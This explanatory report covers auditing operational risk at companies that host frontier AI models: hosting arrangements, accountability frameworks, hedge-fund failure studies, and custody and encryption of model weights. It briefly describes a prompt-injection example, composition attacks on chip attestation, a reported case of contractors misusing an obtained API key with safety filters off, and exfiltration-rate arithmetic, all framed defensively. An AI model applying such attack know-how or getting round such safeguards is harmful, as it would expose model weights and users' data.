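# Auditing Operational Risk at Cloud and Model-Hosting Providers for Frontier AI

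## Who holds the weights and who runs the computers

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run largely on computers that their developers do not own. A *developer* trains a model and owns its weights, a *host* is any company whose computers store or run a model for someone else, and a *customer* uses the model through either one. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also sells Claude through all three. A customer may therefore depend on a developer, a cloud provider and another company that owns the building. Any of them can cause a loss even when the model is good and every company is solvent. Someone may copy the model, or a host may run it with a fault that spoils its answers, withdraw it, or take payment for computing capacity that never arrives. These are operational risks, meaning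 risks of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. An audit of these risks checks how a host does its work.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The developer spends heavily on computing time to train the model, but the weights can then be copied for about the same cost as any other very large file. Anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer.

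Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Software splits the customer's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights to compute the next token of the reply, and repeats this for each token after that. The machines that do this need the weights in memory, in a form the chips can use, so a host must hold a model's weights to serve it.

Accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic. Many are graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, and Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. The biggest models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so operators split each copy across many chips connected by a fast network.

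A data centre is the building that gives those chips power, cooling and network links, and the industry measures its capacity in megawatts. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, according to ComplexDiscovery's *What Akamai’s reported Anthropic deal means for legal-AI vendor risk* (2026), a trade-press analysis. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

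### Four hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents machines from a general-purpose cloud and runs its own model on them. Customers send their requests to the developer and pay it, and the developer pays the cloud. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the cloud in this kind of rental responsible for computing hardware, storage and networking. The tenant is responsible for the operating system, the software that serves the model, the safety filters and the monitoring. The developer owns the weights, and its engineers control the machines through software. The cloud's technicians have physical access to those machines, and the cloud's own software usually runs underneath the developer's. A customer whose requests fail complains to the developer, which may or may not recover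 compensation from the cloud.

In the second arrangement, cloud providers sell other companies' models to customers who already have a cloud account, through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform (long known as Vertex AI). The developer still owns the weights, but the answers to the other questions vary between platforms and even within them. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), says the most fundamental distinction between the ways of buying Claude is who operates the inference software.

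AWS runs the models on Bedrock. In each region it keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer and, according to AWS's *Data protection* page, copies the developer's inference and training software into that account after the developer delivers the model. The developer owns the model but has no access to the account, the logs or customers' prompts. AWS also handles billing, sets the rate limits and takes support calls.

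Anthropic operates the inference for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform, and Microsoft names Anthropic as both the data processor and the provider of the service-level agreement (the promise about uptime). InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft itself runs the inference for OpenAI's models on the same platform. It also quotes an engineer who expected Anthropic's role as operator to cause friction in German companies, where OpenAI's models on Azure (Microsoft's cloud) are much easier to get approved.

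Anthropic describes six such forms for Claude alone in *Claude Platform on AWS*, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* and *Claude on Google Cloud*.

| Form in which a cloud sells Claude | Who runs the model | Whose infrastructure | Who bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic-managed, possibly outside AWS | AWS |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft |
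| Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic-managed | Microsoft |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google | Google |

In four of the six cases, the company that sends the invoice does not run the model, so a buyer who uses the invoice to decide whom to audit will often choose the wrong company.

In the third arrangement, a developer rents a whole cluster or site from a specialist GPU cloud, or even from a competitor. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. xAI's Grok models compete with Claude, so machines in a rival's building now run Claude. Specialist providers can be very new. *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026) describes a deal for 133 megawatts in Norway with Volta Infra, a startup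 then seven months old. Bloomberg named Anthropic as the tenant, but Anthropic declined to comment and Reuters could not confirm it.

The developer also owns the weights here and usually runs nearly all the software, while the landlord's staff have physical access to the machines. The landlord bills the developer and is responsible to it for power, cooling and working chips. The developer's customers don't deal with the landlord and may never learn its name. In May 2026, ComplexDiscovery counted five companies providing computing for Claude (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Akamai and xAI). It advised buyers of legal software built on Claude to ask which of the five handle their work, and whether the contract fixes the routing or Anthropic can change it at will.

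An inference provider, the host in the fourth arrangement, sells access to models that it did not train. Some are open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, whose developers let people download the weights under a licence. Others are private models that a customer makes by training an open model further on its own data (fine-tuning) and then gives to the provider to run. Theft hardly matters for open-weight models, because anyone can get the weights. The risk to the customer is that the model runs incorrectly, since the provider chooses the chips, the serving software and often how coarsely to round the weights to save memory. With a fine-tuned model, the customer also has weights to keep secret.

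The provider bills the customer and is responsible for the service. Its staff control the serving software, though the chips may belong to another cloud provider. Responsibility for an open model itself is less clear, because open licences commonly disclaim any warranty. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for models in its catalogue that it sells as a serverless API (an address to which a program sends requests, with no machines for the customer to manage). Microsoft hosts the model and processes the data, but the model's licence governs the model provider's accountability for the model and its outputs.

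### One request, from customer to chip and back

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on Claude Opus 5.5, using the "Hosted on Azure" option in Foundry. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise a file, the insurer's program sends the file's text to a Microsoft web address, along with a token showing that Microsoft's identity service has authenticated the program. Microsoft checks that the insurer's account may use this model, and its gateway, Azure API Management, gives the request an identifier.

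The request then passes to a service that Anthropic operates on Microsoft's machines. The customer's deployment setting determines where inference happens. Under "US Data Zone" it stays in the United States. Under "Global Standard" it may happen anywhere, and InfoQ notes that a European customer with an address in Sweden may have its requests processed in America. The machines use NVIDIA chips, and Microsoft describes Blackwell Ultra systems connected by InfiniBand, a fast network for computer clusters. NVIDIA made the hardware but takes no part in running the request.

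The reply comes back through Microsoft with two identifiers, one for Microsoft's systems and one for Anthropic's, and the insurer needs both when it asks for support. Any content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure for Anthropic to review. Safety scores, identifiers and usage data, which contain no prompts or replies, go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Microsoft meters the usage by the hour and adds it to the insurer's monthly Azure bill.

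If the insurer picks Claude Fable 5.2 instead, the inference runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, because the Azure-hosted form covers only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The insurer still signs in at Microsoft and gets the same kind of bill. Since Anthropic rents capacity from several companies, the chip may belong to one the insurer has never heard of. Risk managers call such a company a *fourth party*, a supplier of one's supplier.

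On Bedrock, the same question about the same file would stay with AWS. AWS checks the identity, runs the model and writes the logs, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the inference machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* guide. For some models, AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It stores them in the region that handled the request and, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, does not share them with the developer. This is good for confidentiality but makes diagnosis harder. If the summaries become subtly wrong, Anthropic, which knows the model best, cannot see the machines, whereas on Foundry it can.

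### One accountable party for each task

Cloud providers have for years divided security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the usual split, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own data, user accounts, settings and applications. The provider's share grows as the customer rents more of the system ready-made. AWS applies this split to Bedrock.

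That model has two parties, but the insurer's request involved three companies, not counting landlords. CoSAI's framework, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, extends the idea to five layers: business use, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its central rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". In the management charts that CoSAI borrows from, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. CoSAI makes the cloud provider accountable for computing infrastructure and the developer accountable for the model's safety and security systems.

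CoSAI works through an example of prompt injection, an attack in which text slipped into a chatbot's input overrides its instructions. In the example, the attack exposes personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud provider must keep tenants apart so that the damage does not spread. The company that built the chatbot should have filtered the input and limited what the bot could read, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and kept an incident plan. Because each company is accountable for something different, its fault can be assessed separately.

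CoSAI's rule is better than some of its tables. For a managed AI platform, CoSAI marks the customer's part as "Shared" in three of the five layers and the provider's part in those same layers as "Provider-managed". It explains that shared means complementary duties, but readers have to search for the one party responsible for each task. CoSAI also puts Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Services in a single category, although the table above shows that the operator can differ between two products on the same cloud.

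CoSAI's list of roles distinguishes the company that trains a model, the company that serves it, and the company that owns the physical machines. On Bedrock, AWS serves the models and owns the machines. For Claude hosted on Azure, Anthropic trains and serves the model, and Microsoft owns the machines. When an inference provider serves an open-weight model on rented GPUs, a different company may fill each role.

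In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, the security consultant Chuvala similarly concludes from practice that the rule holds only if people divide activities finely enough. For example, keeping an application online and keeping the model available are separate tasks that can belong to different vendors. Neither CoSAI nor Anthropic has endorsed Chuvala's mapping. It also describes Bedrock as rented infrastructure, while CoSAI lists it as a managed platform, so even careful readers of the framework can classify the same product differently.

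CoSAI's framework deliberately sets no penalty for a party that fails in its duty and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

### Who reads an audit

A developer whose model runs on another company's computers wants an audit to show who can reach the weights and whether the host is running the model as delivered. On Bedrock, the developer has no logs to check the second point, so it needs an auditor's findings or tests it runs from outside. CoSAI's minimum evidence for a cloud vendor is a SOC 2 Type II report (an accountant's report on a service company's controls over a period), a summary of penetration tests, and commitments on incident response. None of these is specific to weights or to the correctness of a model's output.

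Customers care more about their own data and service. They want to know which company processes their prompts and in which country, and who will tell them about a breach and how fast. They often have to ask through an intermediary. ComplexDiscovery advises law firms that use a Claude-based product to ask its vendor these questions, because they will see only the vendor's logs and promises. A company that buys Claude on Bedrock should get evidence about the platform from AWS and evidence about the model from Anthropic.

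In CoSAI's examples, auditors from the US Food and Drug Administration ask a hospital who validated a diagnostic tool's outputs before it went into use, and what the hospital did when the underlying model changed. Bank examiners ask who had the authority to review a credit model for bias and who signed off on the risk. The hospital and the bank run neither the model nor the machines, so both need to get the answers from their suppliers beforehand. Some of the answers depend on the host. For the version of Claude that Google manages, Google sets the retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* guide. A hospital that buys that version and follows only Anthropic's calendar could miss the deadline for validating a replacement.

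## Operational risk and investment risk

Banks have to hold capital against operational risk, and the short definition given earlier follows the one their supervisors use. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, defines operational risk in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, a total that helps decide how much capital a bank needs. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes damage to reputation and strategic risk (roughly, the risk of choosing the wrong business plan).

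Investment risk is the risk that an asset or company proves worth less than the buyer paid for it. McDonald (2016), in *A Guide to Hedge Fund Business & Operational Due Diligence*, points out that market risk can bring an investor a gain or a loss, while operational risk can only bring a loss. An investor in a cloud company may profit from a bold bet on chip prices, but a customer who stores a model there gains nothing if the company is careless with its passwords. The company can save money by being careless, however. A host that never tests its backup site saves the cost of the test, while its customers bear any outage that follows.

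Whether a loss counts as operational can depend on who bears it. If a cloud provider decides to stop renting out a type of chip, that is a strategic choice, and Basel's definition would exclude any resulting loss from the provider's operational risk. For a customer whose product runs on those chips, the same decision is an external event, and the resulting loss is operational. An auditor working for the customer should list such a decision as an operational risk.

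Operational risk is also hard to measure. The current Basel rules, in force since January 2023, no longer let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for it. Banks instead use a standard formula that starts from their income, and larger banks must also include their own past losses. A GPU cloud that opened last year has little loss history to use in such a formula.

### Good strategies and bad back offices

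Hedge-fund investors learned to check operational risk and investment risk separately. Hedge funds raise money privately from institutions and wealthy people and disclose little in public. An investor could study a manager's record and trading strategy in detail and still lose everything because of problems in the back office, the staff and systems that record trades, value the holdings and move cash.

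In 2003 Christopher Kundro and Stuart Feffer, partners at the consultancy Capco, quantified this using a private database of 100 hedge funds that had failed over 20 years. The database recorded each fund's losses, lawsuits and root causes of failure. According to Hedgeweek's *Study shows operational risk is key factor in hedge fund failures*, they counted a fund as failed only if something outside the managers' control forced it to stop investing, which excluded the more common case of managers who chose to close.

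Kundro and Feffer attribute half of the failures to operational risk alone and 38% to investment risk alone. McDonald attributes the rest to a mixture of risks (6%) and business risk (6%), meaning trouble at the management firm itself, such as too little income to cover its overheads.

Hedgeweek reports that misrepresentation, theft or unauthorised trading featured in 85% of the operational failures. At the Manhattan fund, someone allegedly invented account statements to hide large losses, and for more than three years neither the auditor nor the administrator (the outside firm that keeps a fund's books) noticed. By McDonald's breakdown, only 7% of the operational failures came purely from inadequate technology, processes or staff, the category closest to what most customers worry about at a cloud provider.

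Kundro and Feffer also noticed that most managers did not set out to defraud anyone. Many had poor results first, then adjusted their valuations to buy time until things improved. If a manager loses money on trades and then hides the losses, the fund has both an investment problem and an operational one, so counting the case under "operational risk alone" is a judgement call.

Christory, Daul and Giraud classified failures differently. Of the 109 failures they studied from 1994 to 2005, they attributed 54% to fraud, 33% to financial causes and 13% to operational risk, according to McDonald. Counting fraud as operational risk would raise the operational share to 67%.

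A bigger problem with both studies is that they include only funds that failed. Nobody counted the badly run funds that survived, so the studies can't show how likely a fund with a bad back office is to fail. About 6,000 hedge funds existed in 2003, and some 700 had closed in 2002 alone, so 100 forced failures over 20 years is a small and selected group. Castle Hall Alternatives, a due diligence consultancy, later listed 327 operational failures up to June 2009. Holt reports that Castle Hall called such failures "material, but not pervasive", since they amounted to a few percent of active funds. Hedgeweek puts the losses at about $64 billion from Bernard Madoff's fraud and about $15 billion from the rest. Capco sold services to financial firms and Castle Hall sold due diligence, so neither had a commercial reason to understate the risk.

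### Fifty, 54 or 56 per cent

Writers cite three different figures for the Capco result. One of them, 50%, is the share of hedge fund failures that Kundro and Feffer attributed to operational risk alone. Financial Planning's *50% of Hedge Fund Failures Due To In-House Mismanagement* reports it as 50 of the 100 funds, and *Valuation issues and operational risk in hedge funds* (Kundro and Feffer, 2004) describes it as about half of catastrophic cases.

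The 56% figure appears in Opalesque's *The curious findings of a hedge fund due diligence expert* (2004), where the expert, Patric Wisard, applies it to collapses "directly related to one or several operational processes", and in *Buyer be wary*, a trade-press article. It is probably the 50% plus one of the two 6% groups. The mixed group fits Wisard's wording better, and would make 56% the share of failures with an operational cause, alone or alongside others. This is a guess, because the arithmetic works equally well with the business-risk group.

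No combination of the four categories adds up to 54%. *Hedge funds still risking operational failures*, by Anderson, attributes that figure to Capco but then quotes the two partners as saying 50%, so the 54% may be a mistake or an early count. The 54% in the study by Christory and colleagues is unrelated, since it is the share of fraud in a different set of funds. The figure to repeat is about half, from operational risk alone.

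### Could investors have seen it coming?

A list of dead funds is weak evidence that anyone could have spotted the trouble beforehand. *Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) offers better evidence because it uses reports that investigators wrote while the funds were still running. The 444 reports cover 2003 to 2008 and all come from one firm, HedgeFundDueDiligence.com. A typical report was 100 to 200 pages long and cost the client $12,500. The investigators interviewed managers, had them fill in forms, and compared their answers with information from administrators, auditors and other outsiders.

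The answers often didn't match, even though the people giving them knew that the investigators' job was to check. In 21% of the reports the manager had misrepresented past legal or regulatory problems or their own background, and 28% contained other claims that were wrong or that the investigators could not confirm. In 16% of cases the fund and its administrator described different rules about who had to sign before money moved. In conversation, one manager overstated the fund's assets by more than $300 million.

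Brown and colleagues then boiled the reports down to a single number per fund, the *ω-score* (omega-score). They used canonical correlation, a method that finds the strongest link between two groups of variables. In one group, X, they put facts from commercial databases that earlier researchers had tied to fund closures, including past returns, volatility, size, age, fees, borrowing and how long investors had to wait to withdraw money. In the other group, Y, they put findings from the due diligence reports, such as who audited the fund, who priced its holdings, who kept its accounts and whether the manager had misstated facts. The method picks the weights a and b that make the two weighted sums line up as closely as possible:

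maximise corr(a·X, b·Y)

A fund's ω-score is its value of b·Y, so the score comes from the due diligence findings alone. The highest possible correlation between the two sums was 0.48, which is moderate (they share about 23% of their variance).

Having a Big Four auditor had the strongest association with the score, lowering it by 0.90 in the regression. Outside pricing of the holdings also went with a lower score (a coefficient of −0.39). In-house accounting went with a higher score (0.42), as did misstatements (0.23), and funds with both had a further increase (0.40). The quality of the rules on signatures had little association with the score (0.09, not statistically significant).

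Funds with higher scores were more likely to die after the report date. This effect is barely significant at the 5% level, with t-values slightly above 2, and Brown and colleagues counted some funds as dead that had only stopped reporting to a database. Higher scores were also associated with worse later returns after adjusting for market factors, with a t-value of about −7.

The link to failure is nevertheless the sturdier of the two findings. In a draft from June 2009, Brown and colleagues reported that conflicting information from managers went with *higher* later returns, taken at face value, and that funds with verification problems were more likely to fail. By November the result on returns had reversed, but the result on failure remained. The group's earlier work also supports the link to failure. In *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2008)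 built a version of the score from public filings, using past legal or regulatory trouble as a stand-in for operational risk. The abstract of the published article ranks operational risk above financial risk as an explanation of fund failure.

Big Four firms screen their clients and may turn the worst managers away, so this evidence does not prove that a better auditor would have saved a bad fund.

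Investors didn't seem to care much about operational risk. Clients tended to order a report when a fund's returns and inflows were near their peak, and investors kept putting money into funds with high past returns, whatever the ω-score. After the reports came out, the funds attracted more new money than similar funds of the same size, age and past performance. The inflows come from all investors and each report went first to one client, so some clients may have read their report and decided against the fund. But the client who ordered a report could be a large investor, since the biggest investor in these funds held 21% of the assets on average, and other clients could pay to see the reports.

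### One GPU cloud, two memos

Kettleby Compute, a fictional specialist GPU cloud, paid $800 million for 20,000 chips and their network, borrowing $600 million of it at 10% interest. It repays $120 million of the principal each year. A lender's analyst and a developer's security team each write a memo about the company in the same month, and again a year later.

The lender's analyst looks at debt, utilisation (the share of available hours that customers rent) and how fast the chips lose value.

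| Kettleby Compute (invented) | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2.50 | $1.60 |
| Utilisation | 85% | 85% |
| Revenue | $372m | $238m |
| Running costs | $110m | $120m |
| Interest and loan repayments | $180m | $168m |
| Cash left over | $82m | −$50m |

In year one the analyst passes Kettleby. With their cost spread over five years, the chips lose $160 million of value a year, which leaves a pre-tax profit of $42 million. The analyst warns that the profit would shrink to $2 million if the chips lasted only four years, but the cash comfortably covers the loan payments.

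The developer's team wants to rent 2,000 of those chips for a year, at a cost of about $44 million, and to keep the weights of its best model there. It asks about key management, failover, subcontractors and exit. It finds that 31 of Kettleby's 90 staff can open the vault that holds the keys for decrypting customers' files. Kettleby has a written failover plan for moving work to a second site when the main one goes down, but nobody has ever tried it, and the second site has spare chips for only a tenth of the customers. An outside contractor, whom the developer's draft contract doesn't mention, replaces broken disks and takes the old ones away. When a customer leaves, Kettleby promises to delete everything but offers no proof. The team turns Kettleby down.

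Both memos are right. If someone copied the developer's model, Kettleby might lose that customer and its $44 million of revenue, but it would still have $38 million left after paying its lenders. The developer would have lost control of a model that cost, say, $1 billion to train. The leak is a footnote in the lender's memo because the lender has very little to lose from it.

By year two, Kettleby has spent an extra $10 million on its operations. Customers now hold their own keys, and staff have deliberately shut down a hall of machines and moved its work elsewhere within the hour. The contract names every subcontractor, the company shows customers evidence of deletion, and a customer can move out completely in 60 days. But a new generation of chips has come on the market, and the hourly price of Kettleby's older chips has dropped by more than a third. The company is $50 million short for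 the year and has $70 million in the bank. The lender's analyst recommends against another loan, while the developer's team approves the site for storing weights and notes the company's finances.

### When the host runs out of money

The risk described in that note is hard to classify. Kettleby is short of cash because the price of computing fell, which is plainly investment risk. But if the company goes under, the developer loses access to the machines it uses, and its files are left on disks in a building controlled by a lender or a court-appointed manager. The developer bought no shares and made no loan, so from its side this is a service failure like any other.

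Hedge-fund practice is of limited help here. McDonald would classify the collapse of a management firm as business risk, separate from both operational and investment risk. But a hedge fund's cash and securities typically sit in an account at a *prime broker*, a separate bank or securities firm, so they are held elsewhere when the manager's company fails, whereas a model host keeps the weights on its own premises.

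Banks have a similar overlap, and the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) suggests that a bank's list of operational risks can flag items on the boundary with credit or market risk. It also asks banks to assume that disruptions will happen and to plan how to keep critical services going. For Kettleby, this means that insolvency belongs in both memos. The lender wants to know how likely insolvency is and how much money it would recover, while the developer wants to know whether it could get out in time.

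The developer can answer part of its question from the lender's figures. Kettleby's $70 million covers this year's gap of $50 million. If prices stay where they are, next year's gap will be about $38 million, and the money will run out partway through the year. The developer needs 60 days to leave, so it has time, provided it monitors Kettleby's accounts and the lenders don't withdraw their support early. If moving out took 18 months, the same finances would be a reason to refuse. Any money the developer had paid in advance is a separate exposure.

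Financial trouble can also cause operational problems well before a bankruptcy. The managers in the Capco study who doctored their valuations did so after bad results. A host that is short of cash may be tempted to leave security jobs unfilled or rent out chips it had promised to keep spare for failover. The operational reviewer therefore has a reason to read the investor's memo even if the host looks nowhere near collapse.

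### Where the hedge-fund comparison stops working

Some of the questions investors ask about a fund's cash apply almost word for word to a host's model weights. McDonald advises investors to trace how cash gets into a fund and how it can leave, to look for a rule that two people must approve each transfer, and to ask who can change that rule. Brown and colleagues add that requiring two signatures gives little protection if the signers aren't independent of each other.

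Capco's finding that half of hedge fund failures were operational can't be used to estimate what share of GPU clouds will fail this way. The operational failures Capco counted were mostly cases of managers deceiving their investors, whereas a host that runs a model with the wrong settings has usually made an honest mistake. Nobody seems to have collected a comparable set of failures among model hosts.

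Stealing model weights also differs from stealing money, which leaves a shortfall in the accounts. Theft was the most common cause of failure in Castle Hall's list, followed by assets that never existed, and an outsider can often catch either one by asking an independent bank or broker for the balance. A thief who copies weights leaves the original file unchanged, and the model goes on answering requests. Someone therefore has to detect the copying itself, though counting is still useful for checking that the chips a customer has paid for are there.

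Using more hosts also increases the risk of a leak, whereas investing in more funds limits the loss from any one fraud. An investor who splits money equally among five funds loses at most a fifth of it to a fraud at one of them, but a developer who places the same model with five hosts can lose all the weights through a leak at any one. If each host independently had a 2% chance a year of losing the weights (a made-up figure), the yearly risk would be 2% with one host and nearly 10% with five. Having five hosts would also make an outage easier to survive, so a developer has to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of an outage.

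The losses from a hedge-fund fraud fall mainly on investors who chose the fund, but a copied AI model can be used to harm people who have never heard of its developer or host. For example, someone who copies a model that is good at breaking into computers can run it without the developer's safety filters. Basel's definition covers the company's own losses, so it counts this harm only to the extent that a court or regulator makes the company pay for it. Banks are a closer comparison than hedge funds, because a failing bank can also hurt people who never dealt with it. This is one reason governments supervise banks so closely.

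Finance also has rules about who may hold other people's assets. In the United States, registered investment advisers generally have to keep clients' money and securities with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or a broker. There seems to be no comparable requirement for model weights, and CoSAI's framework has no legal force. A licence wouldn't guarantee that a custodian is independent. Madoff, as McDonald notes, controlled the broker that executed the trades, the entity that held the positions and the entity that valued them, and a two-person audit firm signed off on the accounts. A developer's host may not be independent either, since part of Claude's computing, for example, now happens in a building that belongs to a competitor.

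## Custody of model weights

Custody means holding something valuable that belongs to someone else. A custodian bank holds shares and bonds for investors, and a host holds weights for a developer or for a customer that has fine-tuned its own model. The owner wants the holder to keep the property safe, use it only as agreed and return it on request.

An auditor can check much of a bank's custody of securities by counting. A share is usually an entry in an electronic register, and the company that issued it knows how many exist. If a bank's books show 10,000 shares held for clients but the register lists only 9,000 under the bank's name, comparing the two shows that 1,000 are missing. A thief who copies the bank's files gains no shares, because the register determines who owns them.

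Nobody keeps a register of who can run a model, and an inventory check won't reveal a theft because copying the weights leaves the original file in place. Cryptocurrency is a closer comparison than shares, since a thief can copy the secret key to an account without leaving a trace. But the thief has to move the coins to gain anything, and the owner can then see that they are gone, whereas someone with stolen weights can run the model privately for years. A bank that loses a client's shares can also buy replacements, but a host can't make stolen weights secret again.

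RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites are about Meta's LLaMA, which leaked online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024. These cases are poor evidence of how often theft happens, because the count misses thefts in which the thief keeps the file private.

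Being able to use a model is much less serious than having its weights, because a developer can cancel an API key (a password for programs) when it learns of misuse but cannot cancel a copy of the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key in 2026 and used one of Anthropic's most capable models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks.

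An auditor has to examine the copies of the weights, the keys that decrypt them, the people and programs that can access them, and the data leaving the site.

### The custody record

There seems to be no standard form for recording this. The table below is one possible layout, with invented entries for a model held at Kettleby Compute, the fictional GPU cloud from the previous section.

| What to record | Example entry | How an auditor can check it |
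|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copy 7, rounded to 8 bits, made from copy 3, with its fingerprint | Recompute the fingerprint and search the storage for large files that aren't on the list |
| Site | Hall 2, racks 11 to 18, no other customers' work | Visit and compare serial numbers |
| Key holder | The developer's key service | Read the service's own log of each key release |
| People with access | 6 developer engineers by login, 9 Kettleby technicians by door pass, 2 contractors under escort | Compare with account lists, door logs and both payrolls |
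| Programs with access | Serving software, version 4.2 | Compare with what the machines report |
| Ways out | One network link with a fixed limit; old disks go to the shredder | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size; count the disks |
| Movements | From site A on 4 March, two named approvers | Ask each approver separately |
| Deletion | Key destroyed on 9 September, with the serial numbers of shredded disks | Match against the key log and the list of copies |

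A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Hosts often round weights or convert them to suit a particular chip, so one model can become several files with different fingerprints, and an auditor who searches only for the original fingerprint will miss the rest. Each conversion therefore needs its own line in the custody record, with a note of the copy it came from.

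Forgotten copies of model weights are a weakness. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach sensitive data, and notes that even one can undo otherwise thorough security. It recommends that developers either prevent unregistered copies or search for them regularly, and that they record every sensitive interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. The ban on edits matters even more at a hosting provider, because the company under audit may own the log.

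An auditor can also plant fake model weights to detect unauthorized access. Anthropic (2026) lists such decoys among the security measures it planned in October 2024. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake file, so any attempt deserves investigation. But a decoy only catches people who don't know which file is real, so it probably won't catch the engineers who run the model every day.

Deletion is the hardest entry in a custody record to prove, because nobody can show that no copy remains. The usual method is to keep every stored copy encrypted and then destroy the key, which makes all of them unreadable, including forgotten backups. This does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere. A deletion certificate is therefore only as reliable as the records of who used the key, so the contract has to require the host to hand over those records.

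### From the disk to the chip

Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that someone who steals the disk can't read them without the key. At Kettleby, it would have protected against the contractor who took old disks away, unless one of the 31 staff who could open the key vault helped the contractor. RAND expects 128-bit encryption at its lowest security level. At the next level, it expects 256-bit encryption with the keys in a dedicated management system.

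Encryption in transit protects weights as they move between sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) would also encrypt the links inside a building between chips that share a large model. The standard is a draft from a non-profit task force whose participants include security staff from AI developers and data-centre companies. For connections between buildings, it would require two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one make doesn't expose the traffic. Encryption in transit doesn't protect the weights if an attacker controls the machine at either end.

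The developer can also keep the encryption keys itself. The host then stores only encrypted files, and its machines must request a key from the developer's key service each time they load the model. The developer gets its own log of every request and can refuse the next one, for example after a dispute, but it can't take back a key that a running machine already has. If the key service goes down, machines that restart can't load the model.

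A developer that holds the encryption keys still has limited control over its weights, because they sit unencrypted in the memory of any machine that runs the model, and someone who controls that machine might read them there. Where the host also runs the inference, as AWS does on Bedrock, the key has to reach machines that the host controls, so the developer needs a reason to believe that the weights will not be exposed on those machines.

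Confidential computing is the main technical answer to this. It is a set of hardware features that close off part of a machine's memory, so that the host's own software can't read it. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware of what software it is running, which a developer can check from a distance. In a scheme like the one that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the two work together as follows:

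1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. The host can't read it.
2. When the chip starts up, it takes a fingerprint of the firmware it is loading (the low-level software that controls it).
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with a protected key and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.
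5. The chip blocks the rest of the machine from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts whatever it sends out before it lifts the block.

If confidential computing works, an administrator with full control of a host's server would still see only encrypted data. Experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

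Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws, so a flawed program on the approved list will pass. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about *composition attacks*, in which someone combines several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. They see two promising defences. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, which attests the order of the tasks as well as the software. The other restricts the chip to larger, pre-checked blocks of code that can't leak data even in combination.

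The developer also relies on parts that it may not have considered. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the CPU next to the accelerator. A weakness in that CPU could therefore undermine both.

The biggest gap is protection against people who can handle the hardware. Makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so they don't promise protection against tampering. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever secrets are unencrypted, possibly including automatic erasure, but they say such features take years to develop. For now, a developer has to rely on locks, guards, cameras and honest staff, and at a rented site most of these belong to the host.

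### Limits on what can leave

Weights are large and a model's answers are small, which gives defenders an advantage. If a site can send out only slightly more data than its normal answers need, a thief has to leak the weights slowly. The minimum time is the size of the file divided by the available rate:

T = S / B

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and a site produces 100,000 tokens a second, at roughly 4 bytes each. Ignoring overhead, the answers use 400 kilobytes a second, so the operator limits outgoing traffic to 500 kilobytes a second. Without the limit, a thief could copy the whole model over an ordinary 10-gigabit link in about 27 minutes. With the limit, the theft would take 46 days if the thief used all the permitted bandwidth and customers got no answers, or about 230 days if the thief used only the spare 100 kilobytes a second.

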